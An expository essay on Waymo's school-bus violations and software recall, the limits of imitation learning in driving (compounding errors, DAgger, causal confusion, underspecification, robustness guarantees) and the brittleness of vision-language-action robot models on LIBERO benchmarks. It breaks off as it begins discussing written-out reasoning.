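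Waymo reports that it validated the fix before installing it but does not describe the tests. Engineers would naturally start with recordings of known failures and check that the car now waited in each one. Such tests can show that a known cause is gone, but they reveal little about a lamp pattern missing from the recordings or about an assistant's wrong answer. The remaining failures are also rare, so a trial with a few hundred buses could easily miss them, just as a short test could miss the guard robot's false alarms.

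A more cautious car, one that refused to move until it was certain that the signals had ended, could sit for a long time beside a bus with a broken lamp or an empty parked bus. Remote assistants are meant to resolve such cases, but they can also make a car drive on when it should have kept waiting, as happened on East Oltorf Street. Every later release could also undo an earlier repair, much as a change in prediction caused the defect in August. Waymo would therefore have to retest the school-bus rule even after changes that seemed unrelated.

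Another violation occurred in Austin on 25 March 2026, and the NTSB added it to its investigation (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026)). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA gave no totals, but if its count includes Austin's first 19, at least 20 must have happened after the fix, many more than the school district's figures had suggested in January.

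That does not mean the fix made things worse. The later period was probably much longer than the three months before it, and Waymo may have reported previously unrecorded incidents while under investigation. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the query covers 2,895 vehicles and quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time. Violations can also go uncited, as happened in the first case that Waymo linked to the defect.

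The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. CBS News reported in January that the agency's investigation could take 12 to 14 months. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Waymo's safety record and a single rule

Waymo has defended its cars by comparing them with human drivers. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. In January he added that they safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week, and that he was confident they did so better than people do. He also said that human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year before the district reduced the number.

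People often break this rule. On East Oltorf Street, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. Everyone agrees that drivers should stop, but anyone predicting what they will do has to allow for many who don't.

If the crash figure is right, it matters a great deal for pedestrian safety, because a city that banned Waymo's cars over the school buses might end up with more injured pedestrians. But it is a poor measure of how the cars behave around school buses, because passing one illegally almost never causes a crash. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars in Austin would commit 54 in a 36-week school year. If one illegal pass in 10,000 injured a child (an invented figure), they would injure a child about once in 185 years, so their crash record would look the same whether or not they obeyed the rule.

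On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and estimated from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Crash statistics include this collision, in which the car may have reacted better than a person could, but none of the 19 early violations in Austin. They also don't show whether 17 mph was a proper speed beside a double-parked car outside a school, which is part of what NHTSA is investigating.

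Comparing how well Waymo's cars and people follow the rule requires the number of violations per stopped bus encountered, and the public figures allow only a rough comparison. Waymo's 54 violations a year would be about half of one percent of Austin's total if human drivers still committed 10,000. Waymo's cars then broke the rule about half as often as people did if they made up 1% of the vehicles that met stopped school buses there, but about twice as often if they made up a quarter of one percent. Peña's "thousands" of encounters a week are for the whole country, so they don't show which share is closer. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the figure this comparison needs, the number of times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus.

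Even if human drivers and Waymo's cars committed violations at the same rate, the violations would arise differently. Pickford, an official quoted in the Texas Tribune, said human drivers tend not to reoffend once the district's police have ticketed them. He said Waymo paid each ticket on time, but its cars "were not learning". Waymo's cars all keep behaving as before until its engineers change the software. The engineers can correct thousands of cars within two weeks, as they did in November, but they can also introduce a fault just as widely. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect.

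In the meantime, Atlanta's school district has urged bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo car near a scheduled stop, according to Blad.

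## Cars that learn to drive by copying people

Waymo's engineers had to specify that, for their cars, waiting for a school bus matters more than keeping out of its way. Human drivers follow many such priorities but could not list most of them. In imitation learning, engineers record what drivers saw and did, and train a system to reproduce the actions, so nobody has to write the priorities down. The system may still learn something other than what the drivers had in mind, and its training scores often don't reveal this.

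### From recordings to a policy

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical example from a simulated town. Each recorded moment pairs a camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction such as "take the next right" with the demonstrator's steering, throttle and braking. A neural network takes the image, speed and instruction and outputs controls. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to shrink the average gap between its controls and the demonstrator's. The result is a policy, a function that turns sensor readings into actions.

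The demonstrator was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian, which made nearly faultless driving easy to collect. After training on ten hours of this driving, the policy completed 97% of its trips through empty streets in the same town and 90% in a new town with new weather. In dense traffic, it completed 42% in the same town and 24% in the new one.

Matching recorded actions is itself a narrow specification of behaviour. It covers what the demonstrator did but not why, and only in the situations the demonstrator encountered.

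### How small errors grow

A policy on the road works in a closed loop. If it steers slightly too far to the right, the car ends up nearer the kerb than the demonstrator ever was. The next image is unfamiliar, so the policy is more likely to make another error, which may take the car into an even less familiar position.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Take a drive of T steps, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let e be the average chance per step that the policy departs from the demonstrator's action, measured in situations the demonstrator meets. The bound then follows in three steps:

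1. The chance of at least one error during the drive is at most T × e.
2. After an error, the policy may be in unfamiliar situations and get everything wrong from then on, which costs at most T.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Te × T = T²e.

With T = 100 steps and an error rate of e = 0.001 per step, the chance of an error is at most 0.1 and the penalty for one is at most 100, so the expected extra penalty is at most 10. If each error were penalised only on the step where it happened, the extra penalty would be Te, or 0.1. Compounding can therefore make the extra penalty up to 100 times larger, even for a policy that is right 99.9% of the time.

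The bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach it. The extra cost reaches the full 10 only if all the errors come at the start. A policy that errs 10% of the time on the first step, and never again on familiar ground, still has an average error rate of 0.001. If errors are equally likely at every step, about half the drive remains on average when the first one happens, so the extra cost is at most about 5. The extra cost also can't exceed the length of the drive, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and eT². At e = 0.001 the two are equal at 1,000 steps, and on longer drives the bound allows the policy to be wrong at nearly every step.

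These are worst cases. A car that drifts a little may well drift back, and a network can often handle a slightly odd view of the road. But the training objective doesn't reward the network for recovering, because a good demonstrator seldom needs to.

### Corrections where the learner goes wrong

The obvious remedy is to show the learner what to do after its own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into a procedure called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

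1. An expert drives, and engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives, mistakes included, and a computer records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert supplies the action he would have taken in each of them.
4. Engineers add these corrections to all the earlier data, train a new policy and go back to step 2.

One test of DAgger used a racing game with a track that floats in space, so a kart that leaves the track falls off. With plain copying, recording more of the human expert's laps did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were all much alike, and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle. With plain copying, the program often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in.

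DAgger can also tighten the bound on extra cost. Let u be the most that a single mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. A policy that errs with probability e in the situations it reaches itself has an extra cost of at most uTe over T steps. If the expert can always recover from a mistake at a cost of 3, the bound for 100 steps falls from 10 to 0.3, provided that DAgger gets the error rate as low in these harder situations as it was in the familiar ones. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, for this reason, no method of querying the expert can beat plain copying in the worst case.

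The second step is a problem for cars because the policy has to make mistakes before anyone can correct them, which is harmless in a game but unacceptable near a school. Codevilla and colleagues instead added noise to the demonstrator's controls, so that the recordings included small deviations and how the demonstrator recovered from them.

### A dispute over how fast errors grow

For more than a decade, researchers commonly assumed that plain copying unavoidably makes total error grow with T², where T is the number of steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this growth can be avoided without any corrections from an expert.

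In the older argument, recording more drives reduces the error per step, but the chance of an error somewhere in the drive is up to T times larger than that. Foster and colleagues bound the chance of an error anywhere in the drive directly. They find that it shrinks in proportion to the number of recorded drives, with no factor of T. Multiplying by the worst cost of an error, T, then gives growth in proportion to T instead of T². For a drive of 100 steps, that cuts the number of recordings needed by a factor of about 100, constants aside. The proof has four conditions:

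- Training uses the logarithmic loss, a penalty equal to the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the policy gave to the demonstrator's action. An action rated at 50% costs 0.7 and one rated at 1% costs 4.6.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern networks do.
- The demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation.
- Some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the demonstrator exactly.

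Under these conditions, DAgger-style corrections bring no general improvement. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies did no worse on long tasks than on short ones. But the demonstrators were trained programs, and human drivers are unlikely to meet the last two conditions. For example, a driver might let someone out of a side road one day and not the next. Foster and colleagues show that when the demonstrator varies like this and every step carries a penalty, the number of recordings needed can again grow with T².

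A driver also uses knowledge that the car's sensors don't supply, such as having seen a child go behind a van before the recording began. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested learners that saw less than their experts and found that errors grew strongly with the length of the task. It tentatively concludes that a learner's inability to represent the expert may matter more than a shortage of data, in which case recording more driving would not solve the problem.

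Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a more pessimistic result for actions such as steering. Proofs that count exact matches with the demonstrator work when a policy chooses between buttons, but not when it chooses a steering angle, because the angle will always be out by a fraction of a degree. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the error on the road exceeds the error in training by a factor that grows exponentially with T. If a deviation grew by 10% at each step, for example, one millimetre would become about 14 metres after 100 steps.

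This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die away on their own. The proof uses two such systems, each with its own demonstrator. The recordings are not enough to determine which system the learner is in, and copying the demonstrator well makes at least one of the two unstable. In a simulation of a system built to be hard in this way, doing nothing eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

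The two results are compatible, because they concern different conditions and the second describes a worst case. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues used also had continuous actions, and its errors did not grow. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain copying works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the ideal path, which supports adding noise to the demonstrator. They found that a more complex form of policy helps too, such as one that outputs several actions at once. If the system itself is unstable, however, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in errors in the worst case.

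Action chunking, in which a policy outputs several actions at once, is now common in robotics and works surprisingly well. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested it on simulated robot arms that copied scripted but human-like movements. A policy that took a new observation before every action failed almost completely on two tasks, even with an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations. A policy that took one observation and then carried out 25 actions over half a second did well. A car at 45 mph covers about ten metres in that time, so a driver who worked this way would react late to pedestrians.

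One explanation for why action chunking helps is that fewer decisions mean fewer chances to err. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) casts doubt on this, finding that policies that decide at every step but act on an old observation did about as well as chunking. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) points instead to the expert's habit of acting on earlier plans as well as on what is in front of him, which a policy that sees only the present moment can't reproduce. When Park and Levine removed such plans from their demonstrations, the gap between the two kinds of policy shrank but did not close, so both explanations are probably partly true.

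For cars, it matters more whether a policy that keeps taking in new observations will learn to recover from its errors. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) measured, state by state, what happens after an error and found few states where the error clearly died away. It recommends training policies explicitly on the deviations they must recover from, which is what DAgger was designed to do.

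### Learning the wrong cause

A policy can also be right for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on in nearly every image where the driver is braking, so a network that sees the dashboard can score well by braking whenever the light is on. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake for pedestrians in the road, and it drives well.

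The brake light example is an illustration, not an experiment, though later accounts sometimes leave this unclear. In their experiments, de Haan and colleagues displayed the player's previous action as a number in a corner of the screen in several Atari games. In Pong, the policy given this number predicted the expert's moves better than the policy without it, but played worse.

They also point to an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network given the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings better than one without it. When the two networks drove, the one with the history covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision figures varied a lot between runs, but the direction of the difference fits the explanation. A car's recent path shows what the driver was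 just doing, and it is usually correct to predict that the driver will keep doing it.

Codevilla and colleagues found the same fault when some of their simulated cars stopped and never set off again. If a demonstrator waits 30 seconds at a red light while the computer records ten images a second, staying put is the right action in 299 of the 300 images. A policy that stays put whenever its speed is zero would therefore be right 99.7% of the time at traffic lights, but a car following it would not move when the light turned green.

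Adding more recordings increased the share of trips that ended with the car standing still, and most of the researchers' best results came from 10 hours of driving rather than 100. They then made the network also predict the car's speed from the image, so that it had to use cues such as free road ahead and the colour of the traffic light. This raised the success rate considerably, but some cars still got stuck.

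de Haan and colleagues' own remedy was to experiment. They trained one network that could ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, let it act with different subsets, and kept the subset that performed best. Alternatively, they asked an expert what to do where the different versions disagreed, which took far fewer questions than DAgger. Either way, somebody has to go beyond the recordings. In a recording of normal driving, the light and the braking always occur together, and no amount of it will separate them.

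Seven years later the problem remains unsolved. Park and Levine gave a policy half a second of history and an unlimited stream of demonstrations. Its predictions improved, but it performed worse. They suggest that the policy may repeat its last action, or that the extra inputs may give it more ways to end up in unfamiliar situations, but they do not choose between these explanations.

### Equal scores, different drivers

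D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that when a set of recordings fits both "brake for pedestrians" and "brake when the light is on", chance can determine which one the network learns. They call a training process underspecified when it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data, meaning examples of the usual kind that the developers kept back from training. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting parameters, and then gave them stress tests, with inputs designed to probe a particular kind of behaviour. Models with the same score on held-out data behaved differently on the stress tests in every field the researchers examined, including image recognition, medical imaging and language.

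Underspecification is a different fault from a misleading dataset. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles. Any network trained to do well on those images would use the ink, so retraining would not help. An underspecified process, by contrast, may produce a sound model on one run and an unsound one on the next, and the usual test cannot distinguish them.

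None of their cases involved driving, but Codevilla and colleagues had already seen something similar in driving networks. They trained two networks on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. One accelerated harder and often ran into the car in front. The other crashed less but kept stopping for no reason and ran out of time. Across twelve training runs that differed only in their seed, the success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42%. Starting from a network already trained on general photographs reduced this variation only to 38% in dense traffic, but from 23% to 4% on empty streets.

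Larger datasets do not seem to remove the effect. Park and Levine gave policies the same information and changed only the scale of some numbers, for example by multiplying an object's coordinates by ten. Even with unlimited data, the policies had almost the same training and validation scores but differed substantially in their success at the task. Park and Levine also reproduced the finding that more data can hurt. On one task, policies trained on 50,000 demonstrations did slightly but significantly worse than policies trained on 10,000, and networks four times larger did not fix this. Codevilla and colleagues had blamed a lack of variety in their recordings, which may still explain their stationary cars. But Park and Levine drew both datasets from the same source, so a lack of variety cannot be the only reason more data hurts.

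So a developer who tests one trained network learns little about the next one, even if both were trained the same way. Under the education theory of fault, a company that retrains its network every month would have to repeat the stress tests each time.

### What engineers can prove about a small change

A trained network is a fixed calculation, so mathematicians can put limits on its output for every input within a given range, including inputs nobody has tried. The claim by Smart and colleagues that nobody can predict a network's response to an unseen small change is therefore false if taken literally.

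The simplest method tracks the range of possible values through the network. Suppose one unit computes 3a − 2b, and each input may move by up to 0.1 either way. Its output can move by at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The next layer takes these ranges as its inputs, and so on to the end. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is still above the highest possible score for "road sign", no input change within that limit can make "road sign" score higher.

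The ranges widen too fast. If two units both compute a, and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the true answer is always zero, but the method treats the two as independent and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this extra width builds up until the limits are useless. Exact methods avoid this by working through the different cases, but the number of cases can double with each additional unit.

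In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used an exact method on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 units, and they proved that several met particular requirements over whole ranges of inputs. Later tools combine the two approaches and can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, mostly for small pictures and changes of a few brightness levels per pixel.

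For larger networks there is a statistical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times and take the network's most common answer. If that answer comes up with probability p under noise of strength σ, it cannot change for any alteration smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, R is about 0.5. They applied this to a network of about 25 million parameters that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For 49% of the test photographs, it gave the right answer with a guarantee of at least that radius.

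A radius of 0.5 is very small. Such a photograph has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and R limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to them. A change of 0.5 spread evenly alters each number by 0.0013, about a third of one brightness level out of 256. Shifting every value by one level, which nobody could see, would give a total of 1.5, three times the guaranteed radius. Two successive frames from a moving car differ by far more than that.

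The claim is therefore wrong for small networks, and for tiny changes to some inputs of large ones. It is close to right for the changes that matter on a road, such as a low sun, a wet windscreen or a bicycle carrying shopping bags. Nobody has managed to express these changes as a radius around an input. Each guarantee also covers only the area around one input, whereas a thermostat's guarantee covers its whole working range.

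Even a complete guarantee of this kind would not make a drive predictable. The policies in the proof by Simchowitz and colleagues are smooth, so a small change in the input never causes a sudden jump in the output. Their errors still grow exponentially, because each output changes the next input.

### Good scores on recorded drives

When companies train a car's perception, prediction and planning together, or end to end, the system learns largely by copying recorded drives. Ullrich and colleagues point out that end-to-end training loses an advantage of separate modules with fixed interfaces, which let engineers check and update one module without checking everything again. A single network has no such interfaces to check, so engineers have to judge it mainly by how it behaves as a whole.

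The easiest way to test that behaviour is open-loop evaluation, which replays recordings of human driving. The network is given a few seconds of a drive and plans a path, which is scored by its distance from the path the human driver took. The next clip starts from the human's position, so errors never compound.

One weakness of learning to drive by copying people is that a network can score well without being able to detect pedestrians. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that researchers have achieved competitive driving scores with networks that receive only the car's own motion and its route.

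An invented example shows how a planner that assumes constant speed can score well. A test set has 100 three-second clips of a car that starts at 10 metres a second. In 98 clips, the driver carries on steadily. In the other two, she brakes hard, at 5 metres per second squared, and stops after 10 metres. The planner puts the car 30 metres ahead in those two clips, so it is out by 20 metres.

| Planner (invented figures) | Error in 98 steady clips | Error in 2 braking clips | Average error |
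|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cameras | 0.4 m | 20 m | 0.79 m |
| Uses the cameras | 0.9 m | 0.9 m | 0.90 m |

The planner that ignores the cameras wins, and would have hit whatever the driver braked for both times.

Networks that receive camera images can take the same shortcut, since the car's speed and acceleration predict most of its motion over the next three seconds. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes this to the usual design, in which the planning stage has direct access to the car's motion. Its network processes the scene and the motion separately before combining them, and the paper reports less reliance on the shortcut and leading scores on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. Because those scores are open-loop, they are only weak evidence that the network would drive better, though they are good evidence that it uses the scene more.

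*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists other remedies. One is to hide the car's past motion at random during training. Another is to let the network practise in a closed loop inside a computer reconstruction of real streets, with rewards for good driving. The second goes further because it exposes the network to the results of its own actions, but it requires someone to define good driving in numbers, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* still calls shortcut learning an open problem in end-to-end driving, particularly in complex scenes.

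In Park and Levine's experiments with robot arms, the policies' loss on held-out demonstrations got steadily worse during training, while their success at the task held up or improved. A developer who stopped training at the lowest held-out loss, as is standard practice elsewhere in machine learning, would have ended up with a much weaker policy. The policy's error in the situations it reached itself, measured against the demonstrator's choices there, was a better guide to its success. Measuring this error requires running the policy in a closed loop and checking what the demonstrator would have done in each new situation. Park and Levine could do both because their demonstrator was a script.

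Closed-loop testing of a car requires a simulator or a road. Simulated drives are also noisy, as the flaky tests in the study by Amini and colleagues showed. To separate that noise from the effect of the random seed used in training, a developer might train 12 networks and run each one ten times on each of 25 trips. That makes 3,000 drives, or 250 hours at five minutes each, for a single weather condition.

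## Robots that take instructions in ordinary language

A robot that learns only by copying recorded movements won't connect sponges with spills unless the recordings show someone using a sponge to mop one up. A language model picks up that kind of knowledge by learning to predict enormous amounts of text. This ability is a serious objection to the claim by Smart and colleagues that nobody can encode everything people know about things like apples and shirts. If a robot can use a model that has learned from text and pictures what apples and shirts are, developers may no longer have to match each human notion to sensor readings by hand.

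### Useful, and possible

In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) tested SayCan, an early system for using this knowledge, on a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. A language model asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the kitchen has none or the robot can't operate one. SayCan therefore restricts the model to a fixed list of skills that the robot has practised, such as "pick up the sponge". The model rates how likely each skill is to be a sensible next step.

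A second network estimates how likely the robot is to complete each skill from where it is now. It learned this by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a successful attempt earned 1 and a failed one 0. SayCan then multiplies the two estimates:

score = P(skill is a useful next step, given the request) × P(robot completes the skill, given what it senses)

The robot carries out the skill with the highest score. The software adds that skill to the plan so far and scores the whole list of skills again, until "done" scores highest.

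Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while the sponge is on a counter out of view.

| Skill | Useful | Possible now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The robot looks for a sponge first because that skill has the highest product of usefulness and feasibility. If it considered only usefulness, it would try to pick up the sponge before finding it and would grasp nothing, while considering only feasibility would send it to the table. Once the sponge is in front of the camera, the feasibility of picking it up might rise to 0.85, and the robot would choose that skill next.

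Now suppose a yellow cloth is in view and the second network mistakes it for the sponge. If the feasibility of "pick up the sponge" rises to 0.6, its product becomes 0.30, which is higher than 0.27, and the robot reaches for the cloth. The language model's knowledge of sponges can't prevent this because the error, like confusing an apple with a red shirt, is in the reading of the image.

The formula also assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, so failure counts as zero. But a robot that fails to pick up a glass may break it, which is worse than doing nothing.

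Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 requests. In a mock kitchen where it had learned its skills, human raters judged 84% of the plans correct, and the robot carried out 74% of the requests. Without the feasibility estimates, only 67% of the plans were correct. The estimates mattered most for 11 requests that depended on the current situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. For these requests, 64% of the plans were correct with the estimates and 18% without them.

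When the robot moved from the mock kitchen to a real one, its planning success rate fell only to 81%, but its execution success rate fell to 60%. It completed about 88% of its correctly planned requests in the mock kitchen and about 74% in the real one. The knowledge that came from text therefore transferred to the real kitchen better than the robot's movements did.

Replacing the language model also supports the objection. With a smaller model, 70% of the plans were correct. The larger one roughly halved the planning errors while the robot's skills stayed the same, so progress in language models can improve a robot without further work on the robot itself.

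Teaching the skills took 68,000 demonstrations, with people steering ten robots over 11 months. Each phrase on the list still needed a matching movement, much as each word in the guard robot's specification needed an equivalent. Ahn and colleagues also ran into a problem like the guard robot's endless pass checks. A person would know not to repeat a finished task, but they had to cap the feasibility estimates to stop the robot from choosing a skill it had already completed.

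### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

A vision-language-action model does away with the list. It is a single neural network that takes camera images and a sentence and outputs movements, in roughly four steps:

1. Software divides the image into small patches and the sentence into words or parts of words, and converts each into a set of numbers.
2. A large network, already trained on pictures and text, combines them.
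3. An output stage converts the result into commands. For an arm, these usually specify how far the gripper should move and turn, and whether it should open or close.
4. The robot carries out a short series of commands, takes a new image and starts again.

Models differ mainly in the third step. Some choose each command from a fixed set of values, as a language model chooses the next word. For example, if the gripper can move up to 5 cm either way and the software divides that range into 256 values, the values are about 0.4 mm apart. Others, including π0.5 from the American company Physical Intelligence, start with random numbers and adjust them repeatedly until they form a plausible movement.

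Developers typically adapt the network to a robot by training it on recordings of people operating one. This is imitation learning, so errors can compound. The network's knowledge of sponges affects the arm only if this training connects the two. Unlike SayCan, these systems usually don't estimate separately whether an action is possible, so an engineer can't look up which half of the decision went wrong.

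These models do extremely well on LIBERO, a popular set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports success in 1,967 of 2,000 attempts, or 98.35%, compared with 96.85% for π0.5. However, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice, so a model could get a high score by memorising 40 movements.

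### Changing the scene and the wording

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of the LIBERO tasks at a time to find out what the models had learned. The table shows success rates for three of the ten models tested.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position or angle | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting position | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
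| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise and blur | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest were fairly large, such as moving the camera up to 75 degrees round the scene or doubling its distance. The results for the arm's starting position are more worrying, because a person giving the robot an instruction would probably not think to check that position.

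Rewording the instructions did less damage than most changes, but this may be because the models made little use of them. Fei and colleagues tested this by leaving the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of ten tasks, and clearly worse only on the group with the longest tasks. When the cameras showed only black, success fell almost to zero. It also fell almost to zero when they changed the goal, asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where the model had learned to pick up the alphabet soup. The arm usually went for the original object.

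Zhou and colleagues saw similar behaviour. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, a model told to pick up the dressing picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle and put nothing in its place, the gripper closed on empty space. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" left the movement almost unchanged. In another test, a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, each as a separate task, but failed when told to do both in one instruction.

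This resembles the car that learned to brake when its dashboard light was on. If a scene almost always comes with the same instruction in the demonstrations, the network can predict the movement from the picture alone, and training does little to make it use the words. It may well have learned the difference between soup and tomato sauce from the internet, but it never needed that difference to predict the movements in the demonstrations.

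Later evidence suggests that "ignoring the instruction" is too simple a description. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, again including OpenVLA-OFT, with instructions that contained competing, irrelevant content. OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% of its normal success with this content added, compared with about two-thirds under other changes to the language. Extra words could not make a model fail if it ignored the instruction entirely. The two studies may have used different versions of OpenVLA-OFT, but together they suggest that words can affect the movement without their meaning determining it. A second model failed in the same way, while the other five kept roughly 60% to 73% of their success in the mildest version of the test.

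### Better scores, and what they measure

Scores on the Fei tests have risen quickly. Fei and colleagues raised the overall score of a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 67.9% to 79.5% by retraining it on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a changed camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting position. It probably helped that they generated the demonstrations by the same automatic method as the test.

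By October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) had reported 87.8% overall, 91.2% with reworded instructions and 96.2% with changed starting positions. Its model had nearly eliminated a weakness that looked fundamental a year earlier, though it still had trouble with changed viewpoints. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for a model trained only on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, on which it scored 96.75%. *APT* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to make models follow instructions better, reports 77.6% with reworded instructions.

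A robot that always picks up the soup will pass any test that only rewords the request for soup. To check that the robot follows the instruction, a test has to ask for something else in the same scene. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) gives results for two LIBERO-PRO tests, one that changes the goal in the instruction and one that swaps the objects' positions. The table averages the results over the four groups of tasks.

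| Test | π0.5 | Video Prediction Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction redirected | 1% | 48% |
| Objects' positions swapped | 21% | 42% |
| Both together, on average | 11% | 45% |

*ΔWAM* reports that π0.5 scores about 86% on Fei and colleagues' broader tests. So the same model can look robust on one test and almost unable to follow a new instruction on another. LIBERO's demonstrations are narrow, so these scores do not show what π0.5 could do after training on more varied instructions. The newer model's 48% shows that the fault isn't inherent in learning from images and text, but it is still far below the 98% on the ordinary tasks. The 48% also comes from the model's own developers, with 100 attempts per group and type of change.

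Chen and colleagues introduced faults at more points between the sensors and the motors. They tried 22 kinds of fault at three strengths in 93,800 runs, and success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Two models that both scored 95% on the ordinary tasks scored 57% and 50% with the faults. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most damage, cutting success to an average of 33% of its normal rate. Errors in the reported position of the gripper cut it to 39%. Delaying commands did more harm than dropping some of them entirely (48% of normal success against 70%), which few people watching a robot arm would guess.

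A developer cannot reliably predict the effect of combined changes by testing each one separately and multiplying the results. In the tests by Fei and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT kept 61% of its normal success with a changed camera and 79% with a noisy image. If the effects were independent, both changes together would reduce its success rate from 97.1% to about 47% (0.61 × 0.79 × 97.1%). When Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes, with 2,000 runs for each pair, the results were consistently worse than this rule predicts. A camera that produces noisy images and has been knocked out of place may therefore be a bigger problem than separate tests of the two faults suggest.

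### Reasons in words

A model that writes out its reasoning seems to let people check whether it has understood. Ahn and colleagues had SayCan's language model do this because the system had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple. When asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, the model first wrote a short explanation that ended with the choice of a lime soda. SayCan then scored the robot's skills with that explanation included in the prompt and produced a correct plan.

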